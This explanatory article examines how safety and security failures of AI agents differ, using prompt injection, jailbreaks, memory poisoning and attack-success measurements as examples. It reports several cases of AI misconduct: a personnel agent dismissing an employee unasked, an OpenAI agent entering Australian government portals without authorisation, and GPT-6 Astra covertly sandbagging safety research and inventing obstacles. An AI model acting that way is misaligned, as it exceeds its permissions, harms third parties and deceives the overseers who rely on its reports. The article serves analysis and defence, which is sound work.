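# Safety failures and security failures in AI agents: how they differ, and how failures without an attacker harm users and society

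## AI agents and the engineering meanings of safety and security

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) chooses which software tools to call and acts on the results. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, keep calendars and search records. An agent can do harm because someone attacked it, for example by planting false instructions in a document it would read. It can also do harm without an attacker, as when it deletes the wrong database, works less well for people who write in their second language, or gets consent from a user who didn't understand what they were agreeing to.

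Engineers commonly call a failure a security failure when an attacker makes a system leak secrets, alters its data or behaviour, or disables it. A safety failure is one that harms people without an attacker causing it. Usage varies, and some prominent documents on AI put both under "safety". But the two words are much older than AI, and in other branches of engineering they refer to separate professions with their own rules and tools.

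### What an agent does

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that tests AI systems by trying to break them, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi et al.). The paper starts from the World Economic Forum's definition of agents as autonomous systems that sense their environment and act on it to achieve goals. That definition is so broad that a thermostat nearly meets it. The taxonomy makes it more specific by listing five capabilities, of which most agents have some or all. The first is autonomy, the ability to make decisions and act toward an objective without direction at every step. The others are observing the environment, interacting with it by changing something there, remembering information about the user or the task for minutes or months, and collaborating with other agents.

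Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent to move Thursday's meeting with the caterer to next week and tell everyone who was coming. The program around the model sends it this request with descriptions of three tools, which search calendars, change entries and send e-mail. The model can only produce text and cannot access the calendar directly, so it writes a short, structured piece of text that names the search tool and supplies the word "caterer" and Thursday's date. The program recognises this text as a tool call, runs the search, which finds one meeting at two o'clock with four guests, and adds this result to the model's input.

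After receiving that result, the model calls the search tool again, this time for an hour next week when all five people are free, and gets back Tuesday at ten. It calls the tool that changes the entry, receives a confirmation, then calls the e-mail tool to message the guests and receives another confirmation. Finally, it replies to the office worker, and the loop ends because this reply contains no tool call.

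Even this small job used three of the five capabilities. The agent showed autonomy when it looked, without being told to, for an hour that suited everyone. Its searches were examples of observation, and it interacted with other systems and people by changing the entry and sending the e-mail. It would also have used memory if it had noted in March that this worker never takes meetings before nine, and collaboration if it had settled the hour with the caterer's own agent.

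The office worker's agent starts when a user asks for something. Other agents are event-driven, meaning they monitor a stream of events and start work by themselves. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a system for a company's security staff, in which three agents watch the output of monitoring tools, use a shared memory to connect related alerts, and rank incidents by priority for the human analysts.

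According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), agents that operate a screen the way a person does have moved from research into production, and a single standard, the Model Context Protocol, has become the normal way to connect models to tools. More than 2,100 agents were built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, within 48 hours of its release in January 2026.

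### Why action raises the stakes

A chatbot that only answers can also cause harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) mentions a user who relies on a model's false medical advice. But a person has to believe the chatbot's answer and act on it for that harm to occur, and may check it first. With an agent, that person often gets involved only after the action, if at all. Suppose Thursday's calendar holds two meetings with caterers and the model picks the wrong one to move. A chatbot would only have named the wrong meeting on the screen, but the agent has already moved it, and four people have read the e-mail. The meeting is easy to move back, but deleted files and completed payments are harder to undo.

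An agent is also more likely to fail at a task with more steps. If each step has a 99% chance of success and errors are independent, a twenty-step task succeeds only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Real agents can do better or worse than this. An error message from a tool may lead the model to correct a mistake, while a false entry in memory can cause tasks to fail weeks later.

Bryan and colleagues treat bias and hallucination (a fluent but false statement) as old failures that matter more in agents. A chatbot that wrongly calls a folder obsolete misleads one reader, but an agent that acts on the same false statement may delete the folder. They also list impact outside the intended environment as a separate effect, in which the agent changes something beyond the bounds that its creator or user had in mind. An event-driven agent can do this when no user is present.

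### Hazards, attackers and what security protects

People who study accidents describe them in terms that don't refer to anyone's intentions. A failure mode is a distinct way a system can fail, such as confusing two similar meetings. A hazard is a condition that can turn an ordinary action into harm, such as a test suite connected to the live database, where a routine test run deletes real records. Harm is the damage that people or their surroundings suffer, as when a patient misses a dose because the prescription was among those records. A hazard can exist for years before it causes harm, so safety engineers look for hazards in advance and rate them by risk. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writers of safety standards, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The guide defines safety as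 freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a system can be safe by this definition and still have accidents.

Security, unlike safety, involves an attacker, a person or program that deliberately tries to make a system fail or serve another purpose. For instance, a dismissed employee might try to get the company's agent to reveal everyone's salary. Lin and colleagues add two more elements, an asset the attacker wants (here the salary list) and a vulnerability the attacker exploits (perhaps an old account that nobody closed).

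In misuse, by contrast, the agent works as it should, but a user deliberately uses it to harm others, as when a landlord has an agent write a hundred threatening letters to a tenant. The word has a broader meaning elsewhere. In car safety standards, "foreseeable misuse" can be innocent, such as when a driver trusts the lane-keeping system further than the manual allows. Lin and colleagues also apply the word to harmful answers that a flawed model gives to an ordinary user.

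The attack most closely associated with agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent will obey them. For example, an attacker might add a line to an invoice instructing the agent to approve it. This can work because the user's request and the invoice both reach the model as text, and models do not reliably distinguish text they should obey from text they should only process. Any agent that reads outside material is exposed to this attack, and Bryan and colleagues consider it potentially the most significant failure mode for agents.

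By long convention, security covers three properties that an attacker can damage: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and an outsider breaches it by extracting a patient's file from a clinic's agent. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the secrets in AI systems also include training data, logs of users' conversations and the operator's standing instructions to the model. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay unaltered, so an intruder who changes a supplier's account number in an agent's memory violates it. Availability means that the service stays usable. An attacker can disrupt it by flooding a booking agent with junk requests so that real customers cannot get through.

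A system can be safe without being secure, and vice versa. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that is safe in normal traffic but can be hacked remotely, and a medical system that protects its data well but treats some patients worse because of bias.

### How older industries divided the work

The nuclear power industry has treated accidents and malicious acts separately for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued its first guidance on the physical protection of nuclear material in 1975 and developed its safety standards in separate programmes. Security was long the narrower field, but it expanded to include computers and stray radioactive material after the agency adopted its first security plan in 2002. The agency began a separate series of security publications in 2006.

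In its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) describes nuclear safety as proper operation, the prevention of accidents and the limiting of their consequences. It describes nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorised acts, but says there is "not an exact distinction" between the general terms. The agency treats harm from radiation as a safety matter whatever the cause, even if a saboteur released it. The working sense of a safety failure is narrower because it excludes attackers.

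Safety and security measures can also conflict. A door secured against intruders, for example, may trap staff during a fire. The IAEA's advisory groups on safety and security have written a joint report on where the two fields overlap, and Lydie Evrard, the agency's head of safety and security, has insisted that measures for one must not compromise the other.

Aviation made a similar division. Qi and colleagues class technical standards and operating procedures as safety measures, and passenger and cargo screening, strengthened cockpit doors and armed officers on board as security measures. The word "threat" also has a different meaning in each field. In ICAO's *Guide to IRM Appendix A Terminology and Benefits of IRM*, a list of terms from the United Nations body for civil aviation, a threat in the safety sense is an external situation, such as a thunderstorm, that the crew has to manage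 on a normal flight. In the security sense, it is a perpetrator's capability and intent to attack.

Safety and security have different practitioners as well as different definitions. Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security* describes how security screeners and safety staff at airports have different training, use different technology and work in quite different ways. Safety specialists want to publish what went wrong so that others can learn from it, whereas security researchers may have to keep their results confidential. Until the attacks of September 2001, security was also a much smaller part of the work of managers and regulators in hazardous industries.

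A well-developed safety regime does not by itself ensure security. Makers of medical devices in the United States already worked under a framework for managing safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, as Qi and colleagues recount. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

Many languages have one word for both safety and security, such as German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Russian *bezopasnost* and Chinese *anquan*. Qi and colleagues write that the United States could often share nuclear safety techniques with other countries more easily than security techniques, because details of its security might expose its own weak points. American officials therefore had to make very clear which of the two they meant, especially in translation.

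Zhao, of Wuhan University, wants Chinese engineers to use *anquan* only for safety and *anbao*, a word from diplomacy and public administration, for security. He imagines a review of a self-driving car whose makers say they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker who could install a fake software update would invalidate that claim. But if the review documents call every problem *anquan*, the reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for evidence about attackers.

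The worry is plausible, though Zhao supports it with constructed examples rather than a count of reviews that went wrong. English has long had both words, but *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) found that the meanings of "safety" and "security" vary considerably from one context to another, which causes some problems in the early design of critical infrastructure. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety risk. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when it put more emphasis on national security and crime.

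### The checksum and the forger

Lin and colleagues use a textbook example from computer networks to explain why the difference matters for design. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a line with random noise, which may change some of it. She also sends a checksum S, a short number that she calculates from the whole message. Here S = CRC(*m*), where CRC stands for cyclic redundancy check, a common type of checksum. Bob receives a message *m′*, which may differ from *m*. He calculates CRC(*m′*) and compares it with S. If the two differ, he knows that something changed.

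A toy checksum, the last digit of the sum of a message's digits, illustrates the steps. Alice's message is 417. Its digits add up to 12, so she sends it with the checksum 2. Noise turns the 7 into a 9. Bob receives 419, whose digits add up to 14, so he gets 4 instead of 2 and asks Alice to resend the message. The toy checksum misses errors that cancel out (507 also gives 2), but a real 32-bit CRC misses only about one random corruption in four billion.

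Now Eve gets control of the line and wants Bob to read 917. She knows the public checksum method, so she adds 9, 1 and 7, gets 17, and sends 917 with the checksum 7. Bob's own sum agrees and he accepts the forgery. A better checksum such as a CRC would not help him, since Eve can recompute it just as easily. The figure of one in four billion applies to noise, which changes digits without regard to the check, but Eve succeeds every time. Mühlberg (2022) makes the general point in *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* that designers expect hazards to behave within certain parameters, whereas an intelligent adversary can act outside the limits they considered.

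The remedy is a code that depends on a secret key *k*, which Alice and Bob agree on beforehand. Alice now sends S = MAC(*m*, *k*), a message authentication code. Bob calculates MAC(*m′*, *k*) and compares it with the code he received. Eve can still change the message, but without the key she can only guess the matching code. If the code is 128 bits long, a guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. The check also detects accidental noise, because a garbled message no longer matches its code.

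Protection against attackers does not always prevent accidents. The keyed code catches noise only because noise, like forgery, changes the message between Alice and Bob. If Alice types 471 when she means 417, she sends a valid code for 471, and Bob accepts it. Likewise, an agent that deletes the wrong database uses a genuine password, and its command arrives unaltered.

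## Three definitions of the boundary, tested on hard cases

Protecting a message from an eavesdropper requires a different tool than protecting it from noise. Lin and colleagues conclude that the cause of a failure should determine whether it is called a safety failure or a security failure. Other writers look at what needs protection, and some treat security as part of safety. The choice of definition makes little difference when a thief copies a file or an agent misreads a date, but it matters in harder cases, such as when an agent fires an employee after a manager asked only for advice.

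### Accident or attack

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as the property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability.

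Their reasons are mostly practical. A funding agency that separates the two can see how much it spends on each. A regulator can limit accidents by requiring tests before release, and limit attacks by requiring cybersecurity standards and an incident response plan. They also explain how the two came to be confused. From the mid-2000s, people who worried about hypothetical superintelligent machines used "AI safety" to mean protecting humanity from the machine, and human attackers played little part in their thinking. The name remained in use when AI became common and people began to worry about criminals as well.

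Lin and colleagues don't always keep to their own definition. When an attacker takes over a self-driving car and it crashes, they call the takeover a security breach and the crash a safety failure, although the attacker may well have intended the crash. Calling the crash a safety failure because the car's maker didn't intend it would make every harmful attack a safety failure too, since no maker intends an attack to succeed. The cause would then no longer separate safety failures from security failures.

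### The world or the system

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by what people are trying to protect. Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the world around it, while security work tries to protect the system itself from harm and exploitation by malicious outsiders. They treat the presence of an attacker as a separate question, which they discuss under threat models. They note that safety researchers, who have mostly assumed there is no attacker, increasingly consider attackers too.

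Qi and colleagues use this definition to explain a dispute about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past the limits its makers trained into it. Researchers often demonstrate a jailbreak by getting a model to explain how to build a bomb. Critics reply that the explanation is too naive to help anyone, so the jailbreak poses no practical danger. Qi and colleagues think both sides have a point. The harm to the outside world is moderate, so the safety failure is small. But the limit was a property the system was supposed to keep, and an outsider broke it, which is a security failure even if the instructions are useless. Engineers who accept this can work on the limit now, before models can give a bomber more useful instructions.

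Microsoft's taxonomy, by Bryan and colleagues, has a similar definition but does not require an attacker for a security failure. It defines security failures as those that result in a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity of the agentic system. Safety failures affect the responsible implementation of AI and typically harm users or society at large, as when a built-in bias gives one group of users worse service. The taxonomy illustrates a security failure with an attacker who changes what the system is trying to do, but it also lists one that happens by accident. Agents pass classified data to each other, the classification label gets lost on the way, and the system shows the data to a user who isn't allowed to see it.

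Microsoft also defines security failures by which property the system lost and safety failures by who was harmed, so a single failure can be both. If a clinic's agent sends a patient's file to the wrong person, it breaches confidentiality and harms the patient.

### Safety as the umbrella

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from Nvidia and the AI security company Lakera, treat security as part of safety. They define safety as preventing or reducing unacceptable outcomes for people, organisations or society, "whether accidental or adversarial", and security as protecting the system and its assets against an adversary. They add authenticity and non-repudiation to the usual security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Authenticity means that users and agents are who they claim to be, and non-repudiation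 means that nobody can later deny an action, because reliable logs record it.

Their reason is that an agentic system has many components, and a weakness in one can hurt someone through another. For example, hidden instructions in a web page can enter through a search tool and cause a user to lose money through a payment tool. Engineers usually rate the severity of software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an open industry standard. Ghosh and colleagues consider it suitable for rating the flaw itself but insufficient for rating the harm that reaches the user, so they pair each type of security failure with a harm that can follow from it. An attacker who plants false entries in an agent's memory, for instance, can cause unsafe decisions later.

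The umbrella definition also covers harm with no security failure. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and the agent cancels a doctor's appointment because it isn't work. In another, an agent that sorts job applications rejects those from a protected minority.

Ghosh and colleagues draw what they call a clear separation between safety and security. They then show that both kinds of failure can hurt users, and say they will use the terms interchangeably. Their definition doesn't support this, because it makes security only one part of safety, and some safety failures, such as the cancelled appointment, are not security failures. Treating security as part of safety is also a choice, since Qi and colleagues cite a definition from the security community that makes safety part of security.

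### Two separate questions

Fifteen years before that framework, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet dealt with a similar confusion in power grids, nuclear power stations and telecommunications. They mapped each sector's definitions of "safety" and "security" onto a common framework called SEMA (system, environment, malicious, accidental) and found inconsistencies and overlaps. SEMA distinguishes harms by whether someone intended them and whether they ran from the system to its surroundings or the reverse.

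An agent that handles prescriptions for a pharmacy can illustrate all four combinations:

- The agent misreads a dose, and a patient takes too much. This is an accident that harms the surroundings, and every definition makes it a safety failure.
- A thief copies the agent's customer records. This is an attack on the system, and every definition makes it a security failure (the umbrella definition makes it a safety matter as well).
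- A power cut garbles the agent's memory. This is an accident that harms the system. Under the definition by cause it can only be a safety matter, because nobody attacked. Under Microsoft's definition it is a security failure, because the memory lost its integrity. It fits neither half of Qi and colleagues' definition, since the system did nothing to the outside world and no malicious outsider was involved.
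- A criminal alters the agent's memory so that it sends out wrong doses. Here an attack on the system leads to harm outside it. The cause makes it a security failure. Qi and colleagues would call the tampering a failure of security and the poisoned patients a matter of safety.

Most textbook examples belong to the first two combinations, where classifying by cause and classifying by direction give the same result. This may be why people so often switch between the two definitions without noticing. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines safety by direction and includes sabotage, whereas the working definitions of "safety failure" and "security failure" are based on cause.

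### Five hard cases

The table applies each definition to five cases that are hard to classify. Microsoft's version has its own column because it differs from Qi and colleagues' version in several of these cases.

| Case | By cause | By what is protected | Microsoft's version | Safety as umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A personnel agent dismisses an employee unasked | Safety | Safety | Security in the taxonomy, though the harm fits safety | Safety only |
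| An OpenAI agent enters Australian health portals | Safety, unless the agent itself counts as an attacker | Safety for OpenAI; security for the portal's owner only if the agent counts as malicious | Safety, because the portal is not part of the agentic system | Safety; also security if the agent counts as an adversary |
| A user asks for something harmful and the agent complies | Neither fits a plain request; security if the user breaks through a limit | Safety; also security if a limit breaks | Safety; also security if a limit breaks | Safety; also security if a limit breaks |
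| An agent mistakes harmless text for an instruction | Safety | Safety, if it harms anyone outside | Security in the taxonomy, under prompt injection | Safety only |
| GPT-6 Astra covertly does worse work on safety research | Safety, unless the model itself counts as an attacker | Safety | Safety | Safety; also security if the model counts as an adversary |

**The personnel agent.** Bryan and colleagues describe an agent that helps managers with personnel problems and can use every function of the personnel system. A manager asks it for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent decides that dismissal is the best solution and processes it without consulting the manager. Bryan and colleagues call this excessive agency and list it among the security failures, though the scenario has no attacker.

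Microsoft's taxonomy doesn't explain why it lists this case under security, but two reasons are plausible. The agent changed personnel records without proper authority, which is a loss of integrity if those records count as part of the agentic system. The obvious remedy, giving the agent fewer permissions, also comes from security engineering. But both reasons apply equally to an agent that deletes a database's old entries to make room for new ones, and the taxonomy lists that case under safety. Anyone who used Microsoft's security list to count attacks would therefore include an accident.

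**The health portals.** On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes this as one of several times its models accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the models didn't reach individuals' medical records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reports by the Guardian and others, puts the number of government systems at four. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by e-mailing a public inbox. On 6 October, it admitted to Australian lawmakers that it had handled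 the incident badly (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

What the agent did is still in dispute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it found a way around blocks that had repeatedly stopped its requests. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of OpenAI's e-mail, the model used the public reporting page to run its own commands on the server and needed no private account or password. But *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes archived code from the website that sent visitors to an address with no sign-in. If that evidence holds, the agent may have gone where the site directed it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was "a hack in the normal sense of the term". When that article appeared in late September, neither side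 had released the agent's logs.

The facts would help, but they wouldn't settle the label, because it also depends on whose system is being discussed. For OpenAI, this was a safety failure by cause, because its own agent did something the company didn't intend, and by direction, because the effects fell on outsiders. For Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, an outside program obtained files that the government calls non-public. Its staff had to treat the event like any other intrusion, whatever the program's makers had intended. Whether the agent counts as an attacker depends partly on the disputed facts, since continuing to look for a way in after repeated refusals is closer to a deliberate attempt than following a link.

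Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the incident offline with synthetic data, as one of 108 replications of reported agent failures. They compared each rebuilt incident with matched controls, which are copies of the test that lack the suspected cause. In the Medicare replication, the agent's browser held a saved sign-in that opened the portal's restricted area. Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek used it to enter in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. So agents built on current models readily use available access without anyone attacking or tempting them. The replication is weaker evidence about what happened in June, because OpenAI's e-mail described a way in that needed no account or password.

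A saved sign-in is itself a hard case. The portal recognises a genuine user, so its access check works as designed. But nobody has given permission for this visit, and the portal cannot check for that.

**The harmful request.** The landlord who has an agent write threatening letters to a tenant intends the harm, so it isn't an accident, but the landlord doesn't attack the agent's data, algorithms or operations. A plain harmful request therefore falls outside both of Lin and colleagues' definitions. Their discussion of misuse covers neighboring cases. They treat it as a security issue when an attacker gets past a model's filters to obtain malicious code, and as a safety issue when an honest user receives bad medical advice.

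Defining the boundary by what is protected gives a clearer answer. The tenant is outside the system, so the letters are a safety matter. If the agent had first refused and the landlord had then jailbroken it, a security failure would have come before the safety failure. Ghosh and colleagues are less clear, since they assign misuse to security in one passage and to safety in another.

It can also be hard to tell whether a user means harm. Qi and colleagues note that some people feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users goaded into offensive posts in 2016. Some of those users wanted to do damage and others were curious, but the posts looked the same.

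**The misread note.** Suppose an agent is asked to summarise a team's shared notes. One of them, which a team member wrote as a reminder to herself, reads "delete the spring drafts", and the agent deletes them. If a rival had planted the same note, this would be prompt injection, although the agent's weakness would be identical and only the author's purpose would differ. Bryan and colleagues describe that weakness without reference to purpose, saying that an agent may act on any instruction it reads, wherever it came from. They list it as a security failure because attackers can exploit it. If we classify failures by cause, the team member's note leads to a safety failure and the rival's to a security failure.

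Wang and colleagues have some evidence that innocent text can cause harm in this way. They took 208 sessions in which an agent had done damage, went back to the first harmful step, changed one element, and had the same model choose that step again five times. Removing text from a third party who was not an attacker cut the harm by at least half in 21 sessions, and removing an attacker's text did so in 13. These numbers depend on which incidents the team rebuilt, so they don't show which kind of text causes harm more often in real use. They also show only that the text contributed to the harm, not that the model took it for a command.

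**The covert drop in quality.** *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did poorer work on safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI's staff had seen the model drop working solutions and make up obstacles. The company then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as research to make models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost no gap.

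No outsider interfered, and OpenAI didn't want this result, so classified by cause, it is a safety failure. Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives as a safety problem. But "accident" is an odd word for it, because a tester who expects accidents can usually rely on the system's own reports to be honest, if sometimes wrong. Here the reports were part of the problem, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Security specialists have long dealt with that situation because they have to consider dishonest employees, and Lin and colleagues list malicious insiders among the adversaries. A laboratory could therefore use security methods against a problem that it classifies as a safety failure.

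OpenAI has not found the exact cause, though the drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the tasks. The company thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. In those cases, the failure was mainly the model's concealment, which none of the definitions addresses directly.

### The case for separate terms

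People who want to keep the terms apart argue that accidents and attacks have different causes and therefore need different tests, skills and remedies. They also argue that if one word covers both, somebody will neglect one of them.

Good evidence supports the claim about tests. Safety engineers can often estimate the frequency of accidents, whereas security engineers have to consider the worst a determined attacker could do. Wang and colleagues found that results from one kind of test can be badly misleading about results from the other. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no harm in 138 sessions that rebuilt incidents with untrusted instructions, such as prompt injection, but did harm in 26% of the sessions without an attacker. A company that ran only the first kind of test would have found no harm. Defenders of a single term can reply that Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of session in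 the same framework, with the same method of detecting harm. That shows one team can run both tests, but not that either test can replace the other.

Qi and colleagues observe that safety work often requires knowledge of society and of the people a failure affects, while security work requires practice in thinking like an attacker and can sometimes proceed without much attention to the eventual victims. The personnel agent is a good example of why this difference in skills doesn't justify two separate departments, since it requires people who know that a dismissal is serious and hard to reverse as well as people who know how to restrict what the agent can do in the personnel system.

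Two departments may also work against each other. Lin and colleagues point out that openness about how a model works helps people find its faults but may also reveal its weaknesses to attackers. Training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair for ordinary users, and a department responsible only for handling attacks has little reason to notice these effects.

The argument from remedies is strong for some measures and weak for others. Defences against prompt injection look for injected instructions, which a failure without an attacker doesn't contain. But judging a remedy only by how well it withstands attacks can lead people to discard something useful. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Hendrycks and Dietterich that an image-recognition defence attackers had already defeated still made a system considerably more robust to ordinary image corruption. Likewise,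 training that a jailbreak can bypass may still prevent many harmful answers to people who never try one.

But limiting an agent's permissions helps in both situations. If the personnel agent cannot process a dismissal, neither a mistake nor an attacker can make it do so. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the credentials for live systems out of an agent's reach and requiring a person's approval for payments and destructive commands. When a simulated user confirmed each action, none of the five models did harm, but one, GPT-5.6-luna, finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence.

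Qi and colleagues illustrate neglect with a hypothetical case in which academics call for "AI safety" rules, assuming these include security. The policymakers who write the rules come from a field that separates the two, so they leave security out, and neither side notices. This risk is plausible because funding bodies do draw this line. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems, for example, explicitly excludes research on securing them against adversaries. Applicants can see this and look for money elsewhere, but the academics in the hypothetical case would not know that security had been left out.

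Using separate terms for safety and security does not guarantee full coverage either. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by a different team (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), examines "safety and robustness" and "privacy and system security" as two dimensions of equal rank, but treats fairness and accountability only as context. It therefore has no chapter under either heading on agents working worse for some groups of users, which is Microsoft's example of a safety failure.

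### The case for one term

The case for merging safety and security is that people can suffer the same harm with or without an attacker. An employee could lose a job because an agent misjudged a request or because an intruder altered the agent's memory. Ghosh and colleagues reason that if the goal of safety is to prevent harm, it has to include harm that begins with an attack.

This is right about the injury, but the right response depends on whether there was an attacker. After an intrusion, the company has to find out how the intruder got in, search the memory for other false entries, and perhaps call the police. If there was no intruder, that search finds nothing, and the next manager who asks for advice may set off the same mistake. The employee will also want to know whether to blame a criminal, the employer or the maker of the agent. The definition by what is protected allows for both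 points, since it counts the lost job as a safety matter in either case and treats the presence of an attacker as a separate question.

Supporters of a single term also point out that one kind of failure often leads to the other. Ghosh and colleagues pair security failures with the harms that result from them. Lin and colleagues, who want to keep the terms apart, accept that safety failures can also lead to security failures. For example, a predictable bias is a safety flaw that a propagandist can exploit. A repair may then create a new weakness, which leads to another attack.

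The trouble with this argument is that a cause and its effect are still two things. Burglars often get in because someone forgot to lock a door, but the owner still benefits from knowing whether the lock was broken or left unlocked. Breaches and harm also don't always occur together. Qi and colleagues write that a broken security property can lead to harm but need not, as with the useless bomb recipe, and the agent that cancels a doctor's appointment does harm without any breach.

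A third argument, which applies to agents in particular, is that a definition by cause is of little use when nobody can tell what caused a failure. Ghosh and colleagues note that failures often arise from interactions between models, memory, tools and users, which can hide the root cause and make the failure hard to reproduce.

Wang and colleagues partly tested this by having two AI models from different vendors independently label 253 reported incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.88 for the adversary, the highest of the dimensions they labelled. A third model relabelled the 72 incidents that had done harm in real use, without seeing the earlier labels. It gave the same answer about an attacker in 66 of them, a kappa of 0.68. So it is usually possible to tell from a report whether there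 was an attacker. However, the models worked from summaries of public reports, which would omit any attacker nobody had discovered.

A data set with a broad label can also cover a narrow range of failures. Along with their framework, Ghosh and colleagues released 10,796 recorded runs of an AI research assistant, divided into a security part and a safety part. About 400 of the runs are benign and the rest are attacks, including nearly all of those in the safety part. They had set out to study attacks, so their choice of words did not cause the imbalance. But the data set's title includes "safety" and not "security", and a reader who saw only the title would be unlikely to guess that it contains so little about agents that fail without an attacker.

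Anyone who keeps records of incidents can avoid much of the dispute by labeling the adversary and the harm separately, as Wang and colleagues do. The Australian incident could then be recorded as a disclosure of data with no known attacker, and a later finding about what the agent did would change only one of the two labels.

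## Why accidents and attacks need different measurements

Knowing whether a past failure had an attacker also helps engineers predict the next one. Qi and colleagues argue that engineers with enough data can estimate the risk of accidents from how often they happen, because these risks stay fairly stable once identified. Attackers keep changing their methods and look for a system's weakest point, so past frequency is a much poorer guide to future attacks. An attacker who controls the trigger for a fault may be able to cause it every time, even if it occurs only once in a million ordinary uses.

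Suppose a company's agents take 50 million actions a day, and in one action in a million, an agent accidentally pays an invoice twice. The company should expect about 50 double payments a day. If the errors are independent, the number will fall between 36 and 64 on about 95% of days, so the company can budget for refunds and will notice if the error rate rises. Now suppose a supplier discovers that invoices laid out in a certain way always trigger the error. If the supplier sends 200 of them, the company pays all 200 twice, and it could not have predicted this from its records.

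Reducing accidents and defending against attacks are also different mathematical problems. To reduce accidents, engineers minimise the average loss over cases from ordinary use, E[L(x)], where x is a case drawn at random and L(x) is the loss it causes. To defend against attackers, they minimise the largest loss that any available attack can cause, max L(a), where a ranges over the attacks. Adding a million harmless invoices to the test set lowers the average but leaves the maximum unchanged, because the supplier can still send the one layout that works as an attack. For the same reason, security researchers often consider a defence discredited after a single successful attack.

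### Harm rate and attack success rate

The usual measure of accidents is the harm rate, the share of ordinary runs that end in harm. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The usual measure of attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Averaging the two rates would make no sense because they are shares of different totals.

A harm rate depends on which runs the tester counts. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, but the team had put the suspected cause into every session. Ordinary work contains such hazards much less often. If one job in 10,000 involves a test suite connected to the live database, and the agent destroys data in a quarter of those jobs, the harm rate from this hazard is 1 in 40,000 jobs.

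An attack success rate depends on who is attacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest existing prompt injection succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest of them succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent, on tasks held back for the test. The model is now two years old, so neither figure describes current agents, but anyone who tests a new agent only with old attacks can still underestimate how vulnerable it is.

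An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If an attack works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A published rate of 5% should therefore do little to reassure a company whose attackers can easily retry.

Real attempts are not fully independent. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single try to 80% for at least one success in 25. If each try had independently had a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The average probably stopped at 80% because the agent carried out some of the malicious tasks readily and others hardly ever.

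*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that lets the probability of an unwanted result differ from query to query. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing that result, the chance of at least one such result in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

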